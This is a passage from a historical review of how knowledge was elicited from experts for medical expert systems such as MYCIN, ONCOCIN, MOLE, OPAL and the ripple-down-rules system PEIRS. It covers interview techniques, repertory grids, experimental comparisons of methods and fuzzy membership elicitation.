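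The medical evidence is less formal. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System*, reported that when the MYCIN group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not. When they could, they gave their reasons so slowly and tentatively that Clancey concluded they were not describing steps they consciously took. These physicians could state the rule but had lost, or had never learned, the reasoning behind it.

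Experts can also give a false reason for a sound rule. Medical students long learned that a low glucose level in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Clancey noted that biological research has discredited this explanation, but the phrase is still a good way to remember a useful sign. An engineer who based a program on the explanation instead of the sign would have made the program worse.

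Experts may also give unreliable accounts of their reasoning because they are unwilling to say how they work, rather than because their skill is hidden from them. *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* draws on the several years that D'Agapeyeff's company, Expertech, spent building such systems and selling software for them. D'Agapeyeff observed that general practitioners with a queue in the waiting room seem to reach a diagnosis quickly from a few findings, then check it conscientiously against many more. Textbooks do not recommend this, and he suspected that most experts work the same way but are reluctant at first to admit it. An engineer who asks for the steps in order is therefore likely to get the textbook order instead of the one the expert uses.

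Experts also leave out what they think is obvious. D'Agapeyeff recalled a knowledge engineer who learned from a chance remark, in the last stages of a project, that something called a "blue widget" existed. The expert could have explained it at any time, but nobody had known to ask and the expert had not thought it worth mentioning.

### What MYCIN's rules left out

Even when experts did state rules, the rules left out much of what the experts knew. Clancey discovered this through GUIDON, a program he built to tutor medical students with MYCIN's rules. He had assumed that rules obtained from specialists would make sense to learners, but GUIDON could only display a rule, not explain why it was true or why a doctor would think of it at that point. Clancey identified three kinds of missing knowledge: strategy, the plan for what to consider first; structure, the grouping of findings and diseases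 that such a plan relies on; and support, the medical reason that justifies a rule.

His main example was RULE543, which concerns patients who take steroids.

| Line of the rule | What the line does |
|---|---|
| IF the infection that needs treatment is meningitis | Sets the context |
| AND only circumstantial evidence is available | Sets the context |
| AND the meningitis is bacterial | Sets the context |
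| AND the patient is receiving corticosteroids | Gives the one piece of medical evidence that the rule is about |
| THEN the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1) | Lists three bacteria of one type without naming the type |

The order of conditions joined by AND makes no difference in ordinary logic, but it did in MYCIN, because the engine tested them from the top and tried to settle each one before going on to the next. It therefore worked out whether the patient had meningitis, then whether the meningitis was bacterial, and only then looked for particular bacteria. Working from the general to the specific is a sensible strategy, but the rules expressed it only through the order of their conditions, and some 40 of them repeated the same opening conditions. MYCIN could not explain the order because nothing in the rule base recorded that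 it was deliberate.

Elsewhere the order had no medical reason. RULE535, about alcoholism, led to the same kind of conclusion as RULE543, and MYCIN could ask about drinking before steroids simply because it tried rules in numerical order. A student watching the program could not tell which parts of its behaviour to imitate.

The three bacteria in the conclusion are all gram-negative rods, the type named in RULE200. The rule base had no such grouping for diagnoses, and according to Clancey it did not even record that *E. coli* is a bacterium. It also lacked the reason for the link to steroids, which is that they weaken the immune response and leave the patient open to infection by organisms that normally live harmlessly in the body. The same reason explains why a very low white blood cell count points to these three bacteria, so without it the two rules look unrelated.

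Other conditions look medical but were included for a different reason. The rule on alcoholism, for example, required the patient to be older than 17, although age does not directly affect which bacteria alcoholics catch. The rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics and wanted to spare the user a pointless question.

The missing reasons matter most when someone ought to break a rule. MYCIN had a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and teeth and can blacken the permanent teeth. A doctor who knows this can decide to give it anyway to a child in danger of dying from an infection, but a program that has only the age limit has no basis for making the exception.

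Clancey gives the example of a MYCIN rule on the protein in spinal fluid, which divided the measurements into five ranges and used 18 certainty factors to relate them to four types of meningitis. When he asked an expert about the rule, the expert summarized it by saying that a value below 40 suggests a viral infection and one above 100 suggests a bacterial, fungal or tuberculous infection. The expert then gave a more general version, that a low value suggests an acute process and a high value suggests a severe or long-lasting one. Both versions rested on the principle that infection of the membranes around the brain stimulates the production of protein. The expert could state this knowledge, but MYCIN's rule format had no place for it, so a physician new to the system would have had to change the rule's table without knowing the principle behind it.

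Clancey recognised that rewriting every rule as a chain of causes would not have solved the problem. Doctors usually cannot observe the intermediate steps of an infection, and a student who always reasons from causes is slow. He thought the experts' short cuts were real and worth keeping, with the reasons stored beside them. But he saw that this would require the expert to become "a taxonomist of his own knowledge".

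Anyone can see the gaps that Clancey described by reading the rules. He also had direct evidence that the gaps made the rules hard to change, because he needed many hours with the people who wrote them to unravel the rules for a new version, NEOMYCIN. But he argued only from examples that a program with the missing knowledge would cope better with unusual patients.

### Vocabulary, disagreement and time

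Builders' most common explanation was that engineers and experts lacked a common language. An engineer new to a field may not grasp the importance of what the expert says and often does not know what to ask, as Musen and van der Lei put it, while the expert has little idea which parts of the knowledge a program needs. Nwana and colleagues added that the two cannot simply merge their ideas of the problem, because each keeps revising those ideas as they talk.

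Clancey studied MYCIN's rules and found that the word "significant" had come to mean both that there was evidence of infection and that a culture was free of contamination. Rule authors wrote "significant disease" for either. MYCIN's advice did not suffer, so testing would not have exposed the mistake, but the rules became harder to understand and change. Physicians also used terms loosely among themselves. They spoke of leukopenia, a shortage of white blood cells, both as a cause of a weakened immune system and as a form of it. Colleagues could understand either use, but an engineer writing rules had to choose one.

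The evidence for the vocabulary gap comes mostly from builders describing their own projects. They may have blamed vocabulary too much, because an expert's mistaken account of a decision is much harder to notice than a misunderstood word, which is easy to recognise once someone has corrected it.

Disagreement among experts is better documented. The specialists who judged MYCIN's meningitis advice agreed with one another only slightly more often than by chance. If specialists differ that much, there may be no single set of rules for an engineer to collect, however good the questions are. Feigenbaum thought getting experts to agree might be worth more than the program itself.

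D'Agapeyeff was more hopeful. In an early experiment, Expertech persuaded 18 general practitioners to spend a weekend writing down how they diagnosed four routine but not trivial conditions. By the end, the doctors had concluded that they could agree on draft rules once they concentrated on explicit ones. D'Agapeyeff later found that reviews by groups of experts were popular and improved the rules. He complained that people had assumed, from "almost zero experience", that experts would disagree.

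Differences between the studies help reconcile the two findings. MYCIN's evaluators judged treatments for ten difficult patients, alone and on paper, while the general practitioners discussed common conditions in the same room and could persuade one another. The general practitioners' drafts were also far from complete, and doctors are most likely to disagree about rules for awkward cases.

D'Agapeyeff found that a single expert can hold contradictory rules of thumb and may not notice until both apply to the same case. The expert then usually resolves the conflict by adding a special case or a rule about which rule to prefer. An interview that covers one topic at a time could easily collect both rules without exposing the conflict.

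Lack of time made all of this worse. Birmingham and Klinker (1993), in *Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit problem-solving models*, still called the demand on experts and knowledge engineers a central problem of the field. D'Agapeyeff thought that the expert's willingness mattered more than seniority. He thought a project would probably fail if a manager had ordered the expert to take part, and he preferred a committed second-rate expert to a reluctant first-rate one. This may be sound management, but the program can end up with the most available knowledge instead of the best.

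### Failure outside the foreseen cases

A rule base can also fail because it lacks rules that neither the expert nor the engineer thought to include. Builders called this brittleness. A program that performs well on the cases its makers had in mind may, without warning, give bad advice on a slightly different one.

MYCIN had no specific knowledge of pneumonia or sinusitis. It printed a warning that users should enter only cases of meningitis or infection of the blood, but a user could still enter a patient with pneumonia and get advice. More gaps in its knowledge appeared over time. Musen and van der Lei pointed out that by 1989 the program had no knowledge of Legionnaires' disease or the infections associated with AIDS, and that better drugs had replaced many of those it recommended.

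Experts can foresee some exceptions. ONCOCIN, a Stanford program that advised on cancer chemotherapy, had rules for when to give no advice. One rule applied on any visit after the first if the patient's bone-marrow biopsy was positive and the count of white cells or platelets was too low for treatment. ONCOCIN then referred the doctor to a senior cancer specialist.

But nobody can list every exception. Musen and van der Lei retold Shortliffe's story of a young woman with Hodgkin's disease for whom ONCOCIN had recommended full doses of chemotherapy. The physician disregarded the advice because she was to be a bridesmaid the next day and did not want to be sick during the ceremony. Even an articulate cancer specialist would not have mentioned weddings in an interview about drug doses, though any doctor would understand the physician's reason at once.

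Clancey's example shows that the program lacks a doctor's knowledge of how a disease spreads. Coccidioides is a soil fungus that can cause meningitis, and people in California normally caught it in the San Joaquin Valley. Several years before he wrote, cases appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to the newspapers, freak winds had carried the organism there. A rule based on travel to the valley would have missed these patients, but a doctor with that knowledge could work out that the fungus had reached the Bay Area.

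These individual stories do not show how often brittleness harmed anyone. Some brittleness is inevitable, since any finite set of rules leaves something out. Better questioning could have reduced it for pneumonia, because MYCIN's specialists knew about pneumonia and the group had chosen not to cover it. For the bridesmaid and the winds, it is difficult to see what the engineer should have asked.

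### Building a model instead of transferring rules

Musen and van der Lei concluded that the idea of transferring knowledge from expert to program was mistaken. The bottleneck in acquiring knowledge, they wrote, lies "not so much with the bottle as with its contents". The expert does not hold a finished set of rules that a better interviewer could extract, so the engineer and the expert have to build a model of the clinical area together, and that model is new to both of them.

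They based their description on a later paper by Clancey about how programs such as MYCIN classify cases. The builders have to decide what they are classifying, which features of a case count, how to group the features into broader categories, what the program can recommend, and which rules connect the categories to the recommendations. In their example, the chain for meningitis begins with a white cell count below 2,500 per cubic millimetre.

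1. The low count means leukopenia.
2. Leukopenia means that the patient's immune system is weakened.
3. A patient with a weakened immune system is a "compromised host", someone whose defences against infection are down.
4. Compromised hosts are prone to infection by gram-negative bacteria.
5. *E. coli* is one of these bacteria, so the program should consider it.

MYCIN's rule went straight from the white blood cell count to the bacteria. Clancey pointed out that the program had no entry for leukopenia, and he supplied the intermediate steps when he analysed the rule. This supports the modelling view, because the chain was not in the program and the people who wrote the rule had not stated it, so somebody had to construct it. "Compromised host" is also more a useful invention than a precise medical fact. Clancey called it a label for a causal pattern that doctors understand poorly.

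On this view, the specialist had to keep correcting the advice of a program like MYCIN because people usually can't see what is wrong with a model until they try it on cases. The corrections don't mean that the specialist explained things badly. The bottleneck remains, but it comes from the difficulty of inventing a model that works.

If the difficulty comes from modelling, programs without rules should have it too, and Musen and van der Lei argued that statistical programs do. Before anyone can calculate a probability, somebody has to choose the diseases to consider and the findings to record. Frederick de Dombal's program for acute abdominal pain used Bayesian statistics and needed no IF-THEN rules from doctors. But if its makers had not thought of schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, the program would fail wherever the disease was common. A program that sorts white blood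 cells would likewise be brittle if its designer forgot that some red cells in a sample may have nuclei.

Statisticians themselves had noticed the problem by 1969, when Kanal and Chandrasekaran complained that theorists studied how to classify cases from given features but neglected the much harder job of finding the features. Munson warned the same year that a program for reading electrocardiograms might work on adult men but fail on women, children or people whose hearts had adapted to high altitude.

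Musen and van der Lei thought that the literature on statistical programs contained little about a knowledge-acquisition bottleneck because of how the early programs were built. Medical specialists chose the findings and collected the data before handing everything to a statistician. The modelling took as much judgment as it did for expert systems, but it happened before the project officially began.

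The comparison is persuasive, but statisticians have important tools that the builders of rule bases mostly lacked. A statistician can test whether a finding helps, discard it if it does not, and estimate how many cases a reliable test needs. Neither statistics nor rule building can detect a finding that nobody thought to record. Musen and van der Lei supported their case with examples, not measurements, and they knew of no formal study of how specialists choose findings.

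### An anthropologist in the laboratory

These explanations all came from people who built systems, whereas the anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied the builders. She worked at Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory with Bruce Buchanan of the MYCIN group on a project that treated knowledge elicitation as a subject for anthropological study. Like system builders, anthropologists question people about things those people take for granted.

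In *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems*, Forsythe and Buchanan (1989) gave examples of mistakes they had observed. Some were faults of interviewing technique, but others were conceptual, so better interviewing alone would not have removed them.

In 1993, after long field research among builders of expert systems, Forsythe found that they systematically left out much of the social and practical side of their work when they described it. She called these omissions "deletions". She connected this habit with the way they questioned experts, since people who leave the social side out when describing their own jobs are likely to leave it out of a doctor's job as well.

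In an invented example, a specialist tells the engineer which laboratory results indicate a certain infection. In practice, the specialist also calls the laboratory when a result looks odd, knows which ward tends to contaminate its samples, and asks the night nurse how the patient slept. Neither thinks of this as medical knowledge, so none of it becomes a rule.

Forsythe used this to explain brittleness. The builders told her that their programs could "fall off the knowledge cliff" and regarded this as a purely technical problem. She suggested that the builders' unspoken assumptions about what counts as knowledge were partly responsible. The bridesmaid would be an example, since the physician's decision depended on the patient's life outside the clinic.

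Forsythe's account of what builders left out rests on long observation, but the link to brittleness is an interpretation. Testing it would require comparing programs whose builders paid attention to the social side of the work with programs whose builders did not. Musen and van der Lei could explain the same failures without mentioning culture, because every model is selective. But Forsythe's account adds a reason why the omissions might follow a pattern.

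James Fleck disputed Forsythe's description in *Knowing Engineers?*, and she replied in "STS (Re)constructs Anthropology". STS is science and technology studies, the field that examines how scientists and engineers work. As her title indicates, the argument had by then moved to how that field portrays anthropology, which has little bearing on how to question a physician.

### The case that elicitation can be simple

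D'Agapeyeff doubted that eliciting knowledge from experts was a bottleneck. He proposed that it can be fairly simple, rather difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the kind of expertise. Drawing on about 2,000 knowledge bases his company had built, he said he could not understand why people had come to think of experts as inarticulate, argumentative and easily bored. In his experience, a confident expert with suitable prompting "will exhaust any knowledge engineer".

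His argument concerns what he called know-how, the practical rules that people learn by doing a job and pass on by talking. He believed that people can put this knowledge into words but recall it only in the setting where they use it. Experts recall little when asked a general question in an office, but when they see a program make a mistake on a familiar case, they often state a rule straight away, sometimes one involving factors that the engineer has never heard of.

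D'Agapeyeff admitted that his evidence was mainly anecdotal, and he had a commercial interest in the conclusion, since his company sold tools for this kind of work. Most of his examples came from business, such as loans to farmers and faults in refinery burners. The weekend with the general practitioners is the only medical trial he described. The doctors produced draft rules and found the exercise instructive, but he did not report testing the rules on patients. It was in testing that the soybean pathologists' rules had fallen short.

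Still, his claim fits the history of the medical systems better than the idea of a universal bottleneck does. He concluded that prompting works without much difficulty for narrow tasks whose parts are easy to identify. PUFF's task fits that description well, but MYCIN's fits it poorly.

D'Agapeyeff agreed with Musen and van der Lei on more than their language suggests. Both sides expected the first rules to be wrong and relied on repeated correction. D'Agapeyeff thought that correcting the rules recovers ones the expert already has, which made elicitation "a journey of discovery, not a design process", whereas Musen and van der Lei thought the corrections help two people design something that neither had before. An expert correcting a program on the spot would look the same on either account. But if D'Agapeyeff is right, enough prompting should make an expert's stated rules as good as the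 expert's own decisions, and the pathologists' rules had not reached that standard. He did write that some know-how is too intangible to program, and in that case he advised changing the project.

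## Interview methods and software meant to ease the work

During the 1980s, knowledge engineers borrowed several questioning methods from psychology to get better answers from experts, and a group at Nottingham University compared some of these methods in experiments. Other researchers wrote software that checked the rules, questioned the expert in the engineer's place, or let the expert correct a working system without the engineer's help.

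### Interviews, thinking aloud, sorting and laddering

The interview was the most common method. According to Heatherton and Vikan (1990), in *An Introduction to Expert Systems and Knowledge Acquisition Techniques*, a project usually began with an informal conversation from which the engineer learned the basic structure of the field, and then moved on to more structured interviews. For these, the engineer prepared topics and follow-up questions. For gout, the engineer might ask which findings suggest it, which rule it out, and what the physician would conclude if the uric acid were normal. The engineer recorded the session, transcribed it and coded the answers as rules. Experts found the method easy to understand, but it yielded only what they could put into words away from their patients.

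Thinking aloud, which researchers call protocol analysis, brings the expert closer to the work. The expert solves a real or simulated case while giving a running commentary, and the engineer keeps the expert talking but asks no specific questions. The engineer then searches the transcript for the facts the expert noticed, their order and the conclusions the expert drew from them. This can expose the order of work that D'Agapeyeff's general practitioners were reluctant to admit to. However, the transcript takes a long time to analyse, and Heatherton and Vikan warn that talking may change how the expert solves the problem.

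Benjamin Kuipers and Jerome Kassirer used a physician's words in this way in 1984. They recorded an explanation of nephrotic syndrome, a kidney disorder in which protein leaks into the urine and the body swells. The physician reasoned about whether quantities were above or below normal and whether they were rising or falling, without using equations. Kuipers and Kassirer designed a computer representation of the mechanism that described quantities in the same way. It contained the kind of causal knowledge that Clancey had found missing from MYCIN's rules, but they had to analyse the transcript in detail to obtain this knowledge for a single disorder.

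In card sorting, the engineer writes the names of diseases, or other things in the field, on separate cards. In the open version described in *Making Sense of Card Sorting* (2005), the expert puts the cards into groups, names each group and states the criterion, then sorts the same cards again by another criterion. A rheumatologist might sort first by whether the joints are inflamed and then by how quickly the disease begins. If the expert runs out of ideas, the engineer can draw two cards at random and ask how they differ. The result is a list of features and their values for each disease. It does not include the strength of the evidence or the order in which a doctor would look for it.

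Laddering produces a hierarchy of concepts. The engineer starts from one concept and asks about broader concepts, narrower ones and others at the same level. For gout, the engineer might ask what it is an example of, what kinds there are, and what other diseases crystals cause. The answers might place gout under crystal arthritis, and crystal arthritis under inflammatory joint disease. MYCIN's rule base lacked this kind of grouping.

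### A small repertory grid

The repertory grid comes from the psychologist George Kelly's theory that people understand the world through personal constructs, which are pairs of opposites such as "sudden" and "gradual". The engineer shows the expert three diseases and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. The answer supplies a construct, and the expert then rates every disease on it.

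| | Onset (1 = within hours, 5 = over months or years) | Joints affected (1 = one, 5 = many) |
|---|---|---|
| Gout | 1 | 1 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 4 | 5 |
| Osteoarthritis | 5 | 3 |

To compare two diseases, the engineer adds up the differences between their ratings. Gout and rheumatoid arthritis differ by 3 + 4 = 7 out of a possible 8, and gout and osteoarthritis by 4 + 2 = 6. Rheumatoid arthritis and osteoarthritis differ by only 1 + 2 = 3, so the grid barely separates them, although a rheumatologist can usually tell them apart. The engineer asks what else distinguishes these two. The expert might answer that morning stiffness lasts an hour or more in rheumatoid arthritis but only a few minutes in osteoarthritis. If the expert rates them 5 and 1 on this new construct, the difference rises from 3 to 7.

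The calculation shows where knowledge is missing, and the expert does not have to describe any reasoning. However, the expert must also rate gout for morning stiffness, even if the question seems pointless for a disease that comes in sudden attacks. The ratings are also personal, which Heatherton and Vikan regard as the main criticism of the method. This can be useful, though, since comparing two rheumatologists' grids will show differences in how they rate the same disease that an interviewer might have missed.

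Programs can do much of this work. Gaines and Shaw's *Eliciting Knowledge and Transferring it Effectively to a Knowledge-Based System* describes one that analyses the ratings while the expert enters them, prompts for further cases or features, and derives rules from the finished table. Gaines and Shaw demonstrated the rule derivation on a published table of contact-lens prescriptions, which covered all 24 combinations of three age groups, long or short sight, astigmatism or none, and normal or reduced tear production. The program derived nine rules that fitted every row.

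In most of the table, people with reduced tear production get no lenses, and among the rest, those with astigmatism get hard lenses and the others get soft ones. Each of the three exceptions appears in only one row, and the program gave each of the rules covering them a 39% probability of having arisen by chance. Gaines and Shaw argued that one can still accept such rules because an expert's cases, unlike a random sample, are correct and carefully chosen. That is reasonable if the expert has remembered the exceptions, but getting experts to remember them was the original difficulty.

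### The Nottingham experiments

Engineers had little evidence for choosing among these techniques until Mike Burton, Nigel Shadbolt and their colleagues at Nottingham began testing them. Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999) review this work in *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods*. The group repeated the same experimental design in four fields, all of which involve identifying objects.

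| Field | People questioned |
|---|---|
| Igneous rocks | 32 geology students |
| Features left by glaciers | 32 final-year geography students |
| Stone Age flint tools | 8 archaeologists |
| Pottery | 8 archaeologists |

Each person first was interviewed or thought aloud, and then did a laddering or card-sorting session. The researchers rewrote everything as IF-THEN rules in plain English and counted the conditions in them. They divided this count by the minutes spent on the session and on transcribing and coding it. If a 40-minute session took 80 minutes to transcribe and code and yielded 60 conditions, the score would be 0.5 conditions per minute.

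Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990) reported in *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* that thinking aloud was the least efficient technique for the two groups of archaeologists. Laddering and card sorting did well and tended to produce knowledge that the interviews and commentaries had missed. Thinking aloud still eventually yielded much knowledge, some of it difficult to get in any other way.

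The measure favoured laddering and sorting because their results are already organised and take less time to code. This seems fair, since engineers' time was expensive, but a count of conditions is a weak indicator of quality. In another part of the 1990 study, people who knew nothing about a field built plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone, so an engineer cannot tell just by looking at a rule base whether it contains any expertise.

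The student experiments allowed a check on completeness because the students' teachers could supply a full set of correct knowledge. Each geology student's sessions covered only about 30% of it, although all 32 students together covered it well. The students made very few mistakes when they identified rocks aloud, so they evidently used much more knowledge than their sessions brought out. Students may not be a good model for specialists, but the result suggests that a rule base built from a few sessions with one physician could miss much of what that physician knows.

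In *Laddering*, Corbridge, Rugg and colleagues later tested the technique on metal corrosion with eight experts, and on acute abdominal conditions with 32 final-year medical students. Software for laddering did no better than pen and paper. Introverted people took longer to interview but supplied more rules. In *A comparison of sorting techniques in knowledge acquisition*, Rugg, Corbridge and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in the types of knowledge 75 people gave about fruit, whether they sorted objects, cards or labels on a screen. Software may save the engineer some work, but in these trials it did not elicit more knowledge from participants.

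*First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of the methods, recommended choosing techniques to suit the task, the expert and the engineer, because interviews, sorting sessions and case commentaries each miss different things and none was best in every situation. Combining techniques made the knowledge more complete but did not settle disagreements between experts or show whether the rules would work on patients.

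### The ONCOCIN rule checker

Software could also look for faults after the expert had stated the rules. Motoi Suwa, Carlisle Scott and Edward Shortliffe wrote such a program at Stanford for ONCOCIN, the adviser on cancer chemotherapy. They explain in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* that ONCOCIN's rules had such a regular format that a program could detect common errors. The checker collected the rules that drew conclusions about the same thing in the same context, listed the possible combinations of their conditions, and looked up which rules applied to each.

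Suppose that four invented rules set the dose of a drug:

1. IF the white cell count is low, THEN withhold the drug.
2. IF the white cell count is low AND the platelet count is low, THEN withhold the drug.
3. IF the white cell count is normal AND the platelet count is normal, THEN give the full dose.
4. IF the platelet count is normal AND the white cell count is normal, THEN give half the dose.

| White cells | Platelets | Rules that apply | Result |
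|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1 and 2 | Subsumption: rule 1 already covers everything in rule 2 |
| Low | Normal | 1 | No fault |
| Normal | Normal | 3 and 4 | Conflict: same conditions, different doses |
| Normal | Low | None | Gap |

If rule 4 had also recommended the full dose, the checker would have reported it as redundant, because it would have repeated rule 3 with the conditions in a different order. An expert who has just stated four rules can see these faults without help, but they are much harder to find among hundreds of rules written months apart.

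The table also grows quickly. Ten conditions with two values each make 1,024 combinations, many of which may never occur in a patient, so the expert has to judge whether a reported gap needs a rule. The method suited ONCOCIN partly because, as *Knowledge Engineering* notes, all the rules it examined drew their conclusions with certainty. In MYCIN, by contrast, one rule can support an organism with a weight of 0.3 while another opposes it with 0.2, and both may be right. The logicians who later searched CADIAG-2 for contradictions first had to decide what its weights meant.

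Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1987) took up the idea in CHECK, a program described in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*. It also charted which rules depended on which, and found gaps in a range of knowledge bases that both engineer and expert had overlooked. However, no such checker could recognise a wrong dose if the rules agreed on it.

### MOLE and its fixed method of diagnosis

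Interest in software that questioned experts directly was high by the mid-1980s. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, recalled planning a 1986 workshop in Banff, Canada, for about 40 specialists and receiving more than 400 requests to attend. One of the programs shown there was MOLE, by Larry Eshelman, John McDermott and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University.

MOLE always diagnosed in the same way, and this determined what it needed from the expert. According to Eshelman and McDermott's *MOLE*, the program assumed that every abnormal finding has a cause and that one should not accept two causes if one will do. It therefore looked for the causes that best explained the findings. It treated findings that a cause explains differently from circumstances that only make the cause more likely, such as the age of a machine part.

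Its main example is a steel mill. A sheet of steel may come out too narrow because a roller is worn, the tension between rollers is too high, or the sheet was too narrow when it went in. The expert only had to name such events and say which were connected. MOLE inferred the probable type of each connection and divided the support equally, so that a narrow sheet counted one-third towards each cause. An earlier version had required the expert to supply these numbers, which Eshelman and McDermott called its weakest link, since experts often chose them rather arbitrarily.

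The expert then gave MOLE a test case and the correct diagnosis. If, for example, the sheet was narrow and another part, the looper roll, was oscillating, MOLE would diagnose a worn roller, the only cause that explained both. If the expert rejected that diagnosis, the oscillation would be left unexplained, and MOLE would ask for another cause. If the expert could not name one, MOLE would ask how certain the observation was. It asked these questions only when missing knowledge had affected the diagnosis. The earlier version had searched the whole knowledge base for possible omissions and found 18 places where a distinguishing feature might be missing, but the expert could fill only one of them.

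Eshelman and McDermott reported uses in steel mills and in tuning computers, but none in medicine. The second assumption would be a problem in medicine because many patients have more than one disease, as CADIAG-2's outpatients did. MOLE could accept several causes if no single one explained all the findings, but it rejected any cause it did not need. If rheumatoid arthritis accounted for all of a patient's joint pain, the program would reject worn joints as a second cause.

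The Nottingham group tested whether a ready-made model of diagnosis helps people collect knowledge about respiratory disease. They asked knowledge engineers to spend three hours building a knowledge base from two transcripts of diagnostic interviews, which included comments the doctor had added afterwards. Of the 55 engineers who agreed to take part, 29 returned usable work.

| Guidance given | Engineers | Share of the 20 diseases identified | Share of the available knowledge extracted |
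|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 75% | 41% |
| A detailed model of diagnosis | 9 | 55% | 34% |
| A general scheme dividing knowledge into three layers | 9 | 50% | 28% |

The engineers without a model did best. Shadbolt and his co-authors, who favoured such models, called the result "extremely inconvenient" and wanted others to repeat the experiment. They suggested that an unfamiliar model may slow people down at first and help later. The groups also differed somewhat, since fewer of the engineers given the general scheme were active in knowledge acquisition at the time. The experiment included too few people to show that models are harmful, but it is a reason not to assume that they help.

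### OPAL's treatment forms

Mark Musen and three Stanford colleagues presented a much more specialised program, OPAL, at the same Banff workshop (*Proceedings of the Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems Workshop*, 1986). It collected knowledge for ONCOCIN, whose advice followed the written treatment plans of cancer trials. These plans have much the same parts: the drugs, their doses, the order of the treatment cycles, and the changes to make if the patient's blood counts fall. The builders put this common structure into the program.

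With OPAL, a cancer specialist could enter a new treatment plan by filling in forms on the screen. One form was a grid of white cell count ranges against platelet count ranges, and the specialist entered the dose in each box. The specialist drew the order of the treatments as a diagram. OPAL converted the entries into the format ONCOCIN needed, so the specialist did not have to write rules or know how the program would use them.

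The form also prevented some of the faults that the rule checker looked for, since an empty cell made a gap visible and each cell had room for only one dose. The vocabulary problem was smaller too, because the forms' labels were words that cancer specialists already used.

OPAL depended on the plans being written down and similar to one another, and its forms would have had no place for details like the bridesmaid's wedding. Engineers had done the difficult modelling for cancer trials and would have had to repeat it for arthritis or meningitis. Musen later wrote PROTÉGÉ, a program for building tools like OPAL in other fields, but somebody still had to design the model. Lanzola, Quaglini and Stefanelli (1995), in *Knowledge-Acquisition Tools for Medical Knowledge-Based Systems*, tried to adapt one general model of medical reasoning to separate tasks, with the treatment of children with acute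 myeloid leukaemia as their example. Their tools were meant for engineers and physicians working together.

### Ripple-down rules and PEIRS

Paul Compton and colleagues in Sydney started from the problem of maintaining a finished rule base. Their program GARVAN-ES1, which interpreted thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research, had proved hard to maintain. Richards (2009) explains in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* that builders had given little thought to maintenance because they expected a long initial analysis to produce a complete model. Compton's group dropped that expectation and built up the rules one correction at a time while the system was in use.

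An invented thyroid example shows the method.

1. The system has one rule: IF the level of TSH (the hormone that stimulates the thyroid) is raised, THEN report "underactive thyroid". With the rule it stores the case that prompted it, a patient who took no thyroid medicine.
2. A second patient with raised TSH is already taking thyroid hormone tablets. The system reports "underactive thyroid", and the pathologist wants the report to say that the dose may be too low.
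3. The system displays the new case beside the stored one. The pathologist must pick a feature that distinguishes them, and chooses "takes thyroid hormone".
4. The system adds a second rule with this condition as an exception to the first, and stores the new case with it.

Each new case passes down through the rules and their exceptions, and the last rule that applies decides the report. The second rule applies only to patients whose TSH is raised, so it cannot affect someone who takes the tablets and has a normal TSH. A correction therefore applies only in the context where the mistake occurred. In the early version, the stored case always keeps its report, but a correction may change the reports of other patients whom the first rule had handled correctly.

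The expert only has to say what is different about this patient, without having to explain anything in general or choose a certainty factor. D'Agapeyeff had found that this kind of prompting worked. The method does not check the medical reason for the choice. If the second patient was also older, the pathologist could choose age by mistake, and the system would accept it until a later case exposed the error.

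The group's main medical system was PEIRS, which wrote comments on chemical pathology reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. The pathologists entered about 200 rules before routine use began, and had more than 950 after nine months and about 2,000 by the end. They added rules as part of their routine duties and needed neither programming skill nor a knowledge engineer. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that PEIRS commented on about 100 of the laboratory's 500 or so daily reports. A pathologist checked each comment, so the rules did not have to be right every time.

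The best figures for time come from Pacific Knowledge Systems, the company that continued the work. Its median time to add a rule is a minute or two. One knowledge base reached 3,000 rules in eight years, with about 28 hours of rule writing in the first year and ten hours or less in each later year. The total is at most about 98 hours, or two minutes per rule. CLOT's builders had needed about an hour for each rule of a first draft. The comparison makes ripple-down rules look somewhat faster than they were, because the two minutes exclude the time the pathologist spent reading the report and noticing its errors, though in a laboratory that was part of the job anyway.

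The company's customers issue more than 80% of their patient-specific reports without a human check. This suggests that they trust the rules, but it does not measure the rules' accuracy, and it means that people who could correct mistakes see fewer of them. The figures come from the company, in which Compton holds a small share.

Pathology reports suited ripple-down rules because the data were already on a computer and an expert read the results every day. The rules cannot use a fact that nobody has recorded, and there may be no expert at the bedside of a patient with a rare infection to notice that the advice is wrong. Experts may also have to enter the same knowledge several times, because a correction made in one place does not apply elsewhere. PEIRS allowed only one conclusion for each case, so reports that needed several comments required duplicate rules, which made it harder to extend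 PEIRS to other common tests. A later version of the method allowed several independent conclusions.

The laboratory stopped using PEIRS because the hospital installed a new information system that could not send cases to it or receive its comments.

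## Asking groups of clinicians for fuzzy sets and fuzzy rules

Besides conditions and a conclusion, a fuzzy rule needs a curve for each term, to show how far a value such as 37.8 °C counts as a fever. Physicians never have to state such degrees at the bedside. In CADIAG-2, physicians chose the words and the system's builders picked the numbers. Other researchers asked clinicians for the curves as well, often a dozen or more at a time, and then had to decide how to handle differing answers.

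### Four ways of asking

*Methods for the Construction of Membership Functions* (Sancho-Royo and Verdegay, 1999) describes the methods in common use. The table shows four of them applied to the words "mild fever".

| Method | Question to the physician | Where the degree comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | How well does "mild fever" describe this patient, from 0 to 10? | The rating divided by 10 |
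| Polling | Does this patient have a mild fever, yes or no? | The share of physicians who answer yes |
| Interval estimation | From what temperature to what temperature is a fever mild? | The share of physicians whose interval includes the temperature |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of these two patients is the better example of mild fever, and by how much? | A calculation from all the comparisons |

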